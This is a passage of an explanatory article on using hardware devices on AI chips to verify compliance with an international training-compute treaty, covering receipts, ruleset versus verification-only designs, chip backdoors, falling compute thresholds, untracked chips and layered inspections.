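| Total | 6 | 5 | 9 |

These records would be small. By their estimate, a log covering a million separate sources would take up about 30 megabytes, very little compared with the data the chips already exchange.

A developer could try to cheat by taking a half-trained model out of the system and bringing it back disguised as training data, with its history erased. To prevent this, the guarantee processors could require either an auditor's confirmation that incoming data is what the developer claims or proof that it is at least three months old. With that delay, a developer would need more than two years to reach 10^27 FLOP through ten successive legal runs.

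It would be harder to deal with systems made of several separately trained models, each below the cap. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge in the interim report that the chips would have no straightforward way to detect that the models belonged together. They expect such systems to perform worse than a single large model, and suggest setting the cap lower to allow for them.

The receipts also depend on the guarantee processor having an accurate record of what the AI chip has done. Petrie and Aarne's most ambitious solution is for the developer's software to report each operation as it happens, while the processor recalculates a random sample to check the answers. The processor could be far less powerful than the AI chip, and they suggest giving it enough capacity to keep up with one of the 192 computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip. They say a working version would be the most significant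 advance among the checking methods they consider, but that it still needs a lot of research.

### Proving compliance without revealing the model

A developer could keep the receipts private. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes how the guarantee processors could combine them inside the devices and sign one short statement that a particular model took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The statement would identify the model by a hash, a string of characters that is calculated from the weights but does not reveal them. A foreign inspector could check the signature and the hash without learning the exact amount of compute, the training data or the design of the model.

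A treaty partner would also want to know that no other, larger model existed. To show this, the owner would have to account for all of a data centre's capacity over a given period, including idle time. If the receipts added up to the full capacity and none belonged to a run above the cap, those chips could not have trained a forbidden model. Nuclear inspectors similarly check a plant's accounts for missing material.

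The method works for a limit like 10^26 operations because a chip can count them. It works much less well for a rule that models must be safe, because nobody can yet define "safe" precisely enough for a chip to check. A chip also can't detect whether someone searching for flaws in a computer system wants to repair them or exploit them. States could still use the devices to prove that a model had undergone a particular safety test, without revealing the model or the test questions.

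### Reporting or blocking

Bengio describes chips that run only approved code, and a treaty built on them would be a ruleset agreement. Under the main alternative, a verification-only agreement, the chips would provide proof of what their owners had done but would not block anything. If a state broke the rules or stopped providing proof, the other states would retaliate, most likely by abandoning the limits too.

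Aarne and Petrie think a verification-only agreement would probably be more stable than one that relied on blocking, provided that it dealt with the dangers that had led states to sign it. Blocking would, however, prevent a government from suddenly escaping the treaty's rules, because its chips would still apply them until it manufactured new ones. Blocking would also work against terrorists, who may not care about retaliation.

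Suppose one state secretly finds a flaw that lets it unlock all its chips at once. Under a ruleset agreement, its rival's chips stay locked even after the rival discovers the breach, because the cheat can veto any change to the rules. The rival may need a long time to break its own restrictions, and the cheat can use that time to build a lead. Under a verification-only agreement, the rival can respond immediately, which keeps the cheat's chance of winning, P(W|D) in the model, closer to even.

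The drawback is that both sides would always have large numbers of unrestricted chips. If the agreement collapsed, they could switch at once to the most dangerous training. Aarne and Petrie point out that fear of such a race might discourage cheating, but that would help little if cheating happened anyway. They concede that blocking would be safer if a state could win decisively, or cause a catastrophe, within hours of breaking the rules. They did not find this plausible in 2025.

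Verification is also easier to engineer than a way to restrain a state that has openly left the treaty. A state that cheats in secret wants to avoid being caught, so a casing that shows signs of tampering may be enough to deter it. Once a state has left openly, the casing would have to destroy the chip before engineers could remove its restrictions, and they could practise on as many chips as they liked.

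Under a compromise that the designers call a binding commitment, the owner would lock its own chips into a rule for a fixed period, and the devices would prove to others that it had done so. Two governments could make matching commitments and renew them well before they ran out, without giving an international body power over their chips.

The designers have become more cautious about blocking since Bengio wrote. The memo claimed that checks on the chip would remove the need for chip registries, location tracking and even human inspections. By April 2025, Petrie and colleagues thought key parts of this vision were probably infeasible in early versions, both technically and politically. Nobody could reasonably trust a new enclosure completely, so inspectors would have to examine some of the devices, and they would need a register of each device's owner and location to do so.

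This brings back some of the foreign inspections that governments resisted during the Cold War. Inspectors would still have to enter the building, but they would look at casings and seals and would not need to see code or data.

### Trusting a rival's chip

A government might refuse to use any device that a rival had helped to design. In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors, or hidden means of access, in the H20 chip it sold in China. Nvidia denied that there were any. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two US encryption standards. A treaty would give both sides much stronger motives to plant such flaws.

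The designers' main reply is to publish everything about the guarantee processor. Experts from any country could study the design and firmware, then take apart randomly chosen devices to check that the factory had followed the plans. The AI chip itself could remain secret. Subtle flaws might still go unnoticed, so Aarne and Petrie think suspicious governments may insist on designing some parts together from scratch and justifying every choice to each other.

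They also promise that the device would never send a report without its owner's knowledge and permission. A secret report would be difficult to send, since the owner could keep the device offline and carry each signed statement out by hand. But permission means less if the chip stops working whenever the owner rejects an update, and a government could still order companies to report. The promise is most convincing for devices that only do verification and have no compulsory updates.

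If the two blocs could not agree on a single processor, each could supply its own. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one would be useless unless the other had it too, and countries outside both blocs could trust the device as long as they did not expect the blocs to collude. Aarne and Petrie suggest that duplication might raise the extra cost from 5 percent to 10 percent of the chip's price, which they consider acceptable. One bloc could still sabotage the other's chips by deliberately making its own processor give a different output.

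The two processors would need a protective enclosure that both blocs trusted, perhaps one bloc's casing inside the other's. Firmware is easier to trust than a casing because a machine-checked proof can show that a program meets its specification. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that AI had made such proofs much cheaper. No comparable proof can show that a casing will withstand every drill or laser, and a proof about firmware does not show that a factory built the processor correctly.

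Factories would therefore need monitoring as well. Aarne and Petrie propose, among other checks, thorough testing of one finished device in a thousand. If someone had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, sampling at that rate would have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one. With 100 compromised devices, the chance falls to about 10 percent. Random sampling is much better at preventing a large secret training run than at protecting a model that a thief could extract from a single device.

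### How far the work has got

The memo predicted that a concerted effort could produce "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025. In August 2024 Petrie and colleagues described a proof of concept then being built from ordinary parts for less than $5,000 a unit. It was meant as a starting point for other researchers and was not designed to meet all the security requirements.

A prototype that monitored a chip's power use existed by April 2025, but Petrie and Aarne were still proposing most of the system as future work. They outlined a programme costing $10 million to $100 million, which is modest by the AI industry's standards. It would need 2 to 10 person-years for a casing that shows signs of tampering, 10 to 40 for the guarantee processor, and roughly 40 more for the software. This casing would suit only an agreement limited to verification, since Petrie and Aarne left the self-destructing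 kind as a possible separate project.

They thought deployment could follow within two to four years if engineers could add the parts to existing chips or use new firmware instead. If manufacturers had to build the parts in, redesigning the chips would take one to four years, and older chips would take a further 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for the most advanced training, a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Even a manufacturer that started in April 2025 would not have replaced the older chips before about the beginning of 2029.

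Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, because companies were about to build enormous data centres that might still be in use when the most dangerous systems arrived. Built-in devices cannot meet that date. States that wanted a treaty sooner would have to start with existing security features on some chips, which can produce signed records of the software a chip has run. These features are quick to deploy but probably could not withstand a government with free access to the hardware. Petrie and Aarne suggest backing them up with seals, cameras and intelligence agencies.

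## What chip-based verification can miss

Even an unbreakable device would check only the chip it was attached to, and only against the rules in its firmware. A state might build something dangerous while obeying those rules, or use chips and models that the devices do not monitor.

### Cheaper training

Bengio concedes that his plan could fail if someone cut the cost of training by many orders of magnitude. Ordinary improvements in software and data can add up to such a cut without a single breakthrough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The study found that the compute needed to reach a given performance in pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Bengio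 chairs, gives a range of two to six for the yearly factor.

Other estimates are higher. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of ten times a year for all stages of training together, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure was between 2 and 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of ASI, has published a still higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. This estimate tracks the least compute that any developer has needed to match an existing level of capability, though the figure of 60 depends on subjective weights.

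Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP when a treaty is signed. The compute needed later would be:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year (FLOP) | After three years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 10 times | 10^25 | 10^23 |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

Even if the computing needed for a dangerous capability fell only threefold each year, a cap left at 10^26 operations would after three years allow training runs 27 times larger than that capability required. If it fell 60-fold each year, one chip could complete the training in about two weeks by then, which makes it hard to believe that rate could last.

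Algorithmic progress might be slower under a treaty. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured gains to a few changes that help more as models get bigger. One of them, the switch to the transformer design that current language models use, accounts for 72 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If that is right, some of the apparent progress in efficiency came from building larger models, and a cap on size would slow that progress. Developers also save compute by training a small model on a large one's output, which they could not do if a treaty prevented the large model from being built. Epoch AI gives an early example in which the small model kept 97 percent of the large model's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute.

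Progress could also speed up. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that AI companies are racing to automate AI research, and warns that running a model able to do this work could quickly make training cheaper, even if no one trains a larger model.

### Moving the threshold

Dean Ball, an American policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, argued in spring 2024 that thresholds like these would not last. Compute costs money, so companies already try to use less of it, and a threshold gives them another reason. In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, he described two bad options for a government. If it raises the threshold to keep up with the largest models, smaller developers soon reach the same capabilities below it. If it doesn't, the rules gradually cover much of the industry.

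Ball was writing about domestic regulation. A treaty against a specific danger would have a harder task, because its threshold would have to fall as training required less compute. Governments could renegotiate the threshold, and flexHEG devices could receive the new one in a firmware update. But any state with a veto could block the change, and a lower threshold would require monitoring smaller groups of chips.

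Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a compute threshold would become less and less informative about what a model can do, even if a regulator revised it often and expertly. They would rather regulate companies that spend heavily on AI research. Chip-based verification could not check that spending, though treaty inspectors could perhaps audit company budgets.

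Negotiators could also start with a wide safety margin. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) describes MIRI's proposed treaty, which would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. If training a dangerous model took 10^26 FLOP at first, the margin would last about four years if that requirement fell threefold a year, or two years if it fell tenfold. This would be a severe restriction, because the largest training runs have probably already passed 10^26 FLOP and the treaty would forbid runs a hundredth of that size.

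MIRI's treaty would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Barnett, who works at MIRI, thinks governments would need some such restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months. Inspectors could interview researchers regularly, and few people can currently advance the most capable models, so a state might struggle to recruit them in secret. The restrictions would work much less well once AI systems could do the research. Bengio's paragraph on treaties does not mention limits on research, but a compute threshold may not remain effective for long without them.

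### Capability that a training cap misses

In September 2024, two months after Bengio's essay, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a smaller version called o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan say o1-mini could beat many leading models at coding, although its training almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP.

Much of the improvement came from post-training, the training that follows pre-training. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that o1's reasoning training probably took less than 10 percent of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. A guarantee processor could count this compute too, but if an operation used for reasoning training adds more capability than one used for pre-training, the total becomes a poor guide to what the model can do. MIRI's proposed treaty therefore has a separate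 limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training.

A finished model can also do better if its owner lets it reason for longer, which uses no training compute. Ruiloba Portilla compared models on a test of difficult science questions. One group needed 1.6 million tokens, or fragments of text, to reach a score that models trained with ten times as much compute reached with 111,300. That is about 14 times as many, although Ruiloba Portilla's post gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times. The gains from longer reasoning levelled off in every period studied, and models with more training stayed ahead at any given length. A cap on training therefore still limits capability, but it has to be lower than if models could not reason.

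A developer could also have a model reason at length to produce worked solutions, then train the next model on them. Ruiloba Portilla finds this threat harder to dismiss because running models is quickly becoming cheaper, but the public data do not show whether laboratories are repeatedly improving models this way. Negotiators would have to decide whether the compute used to write the solutions counts towards the new model's total. They would face similar questions about failed training runs and models that keep learning after release.

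### Stolen and published weights

Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. Companies already publish the weights of strong models, and Barnett estimates that the largest are about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If a dangerous model's weights became public, governments would have to watch every small group of chips able to run it, which Barnett thinks could be effectively impossible.

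This is why Bengio also demands strong security at the laboratories. But such security mainly defends against outsiders, and a developer could smuggle out its own model much more easily. Security also wouldn't help if a company chose to publish its model. Elsewhere in his essay, Bengio argues that democratically chosen governments, not chief executives, should decide which models are too dangerous to release. A treaty would need a common rule on this, since one country's decision to publish would affect all the others.

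States could not undo the problem by agreeing to delete a dangerous model, because ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips and saves earlier versions. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, so a government that had destroyed every copy might be unable to convince its rivals. Encryption by flexHEG devices would help only until someone broke into one. Inspectors can stop a forbidden training run if they find it, but they cannot recall a leaked model. Barnett concludes that avoiding training dangerous models would be far easier than containing them.

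### Chips outside the system

The chips in Bengio's proposal could not be hidden, but companies have already sold millions of chips without the necessary devices. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses data from Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Smugglers may have moved some of these, but others probably belong to small companies that nobody has catalogued.

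Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI's separate survey of large data centres covered sites with only 15 percent of the chips, although it did not look for smaller data centres. Big data centres are recognisable in satellite images by their cooling equipment. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly the power needed for 10,000 H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones.

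The table lists what an observer could see, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and gives a rough calculation of what each site could train. The calculation assumes that an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its maximum.

| H100 chips at the site | What an observer might see | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Time to reach 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | a very large site, difficult to conceal | 1 month | 1 day |
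| 10,000 | unusually large cooling equipment | 9.5 months | 11 days |
| 1,000 | cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | 8 years | 3.5 months |
| 100 | a 12-metre container | 79 years | 3 years |

At the start of the treaty, a cheater would need a site that satellites could probably find. After three years of threefold gains, 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building would be enough. Deliberate concealment makes sites even harder to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

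A cheat might also split one training run between several small sites. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic such a run would create. But lowering the permitted size of an unmonitored cluster would bring many more owners under inspection, and a capable state might disguise the traffic.

New chips are much easier to track than those already sold. TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, the hidden stock could not grow, and they would mostly need to search for chips sold before the treaty. Those chips would gradually fail or become outdated, but they would stay useful for longer if training required less computing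 power.

### Checks around the chips

A state might also defeat the devices by physically tampering with them. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) therefore recommends aiming for hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear safeguards do, rather than hardware that nobody can break. Bengio asked for several layers of protection, and other researchers have worked out what those layers could be.

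States would first declare their chips, data centres and large training runs. A registry would record the owner and location of each chip, and inspectors would check the entries. By 2025 even the flexHEG designers, who had hoped to do without registries and inspections, wanted both.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers for checking states' declarations and looking for what they have left out. Security features inside the chips would record what the chips did. Network taps, which include flexHEG, would read the data passing between chips. Sensors would measure power use and similar signals, and inspectors would rerun some of the declared work on a trusted computer to check that the results and the amount of computing matched. The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Any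 layer, if complete, could in principle verify compliance alone, so a state would have to defeat all six.

The layers are less independent when a data centre is hidden. Nobody has attached a tap or a power meter to it, and if its chips predate the treaty, they carry no monitoring device. The three technical layers would then probably fail together, leaving informants, intelligence agencies and satellites to find the site. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals and found that they pay more attention to controlling known chips than to finding hidden ones.

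The methods also differ greatly in how soon governments could use them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from MIRI, say that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but that most other methods need years of research. Together with the later studies, their report gives roughly this picture:

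| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | usable now | states must let them in |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | usable with little preparation | staff may stay loyal or lie well |
| Satellites and intelligence | usable now | small sites look ordinary |
| Tracking new chips | feasible with today's few suppliers | misses chips already sold |
| Recognising training from power and network use | works in cooperative data centres | largely untested against deliberate disguise |
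| Network taps and tamper-proof sensors | need development | a state could probably get around early versions |
| Counting compute on the chip | 1.5 to 4 years to develop, then 4 to spread widely | few chips would have it at first |

The studies seem to disagree about whether states could verify an AI treaty today. Scher and Thiergart think states probably could verify many agreements, even at short notice. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, rates rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable now but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

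Much of the difference comes from how much access they expect governments to grant. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will and let inspections make up for missing technology. Harack and colleagues assume that states will use AI for secret military and intelligence work. To protect those secrets, they propose special verification hardware in data centres and a jointly checked facility that could examine confidential work without revealing it. At the other extreme, Koopmanschap and Barten consider known chips controllable today because inspectors could, as a last resort, have the power cut off.

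A treaty signed now would depend on the intrusive inspections that Khrushchev rejected, or on switching off valuable chips. Better hardware could make a treaty easier to accept, but experts disagree on whether it would work between rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". The board suggests starting with self-reporting and records that are hard to falsify, since the more sophisticated chips would take years to build and install.
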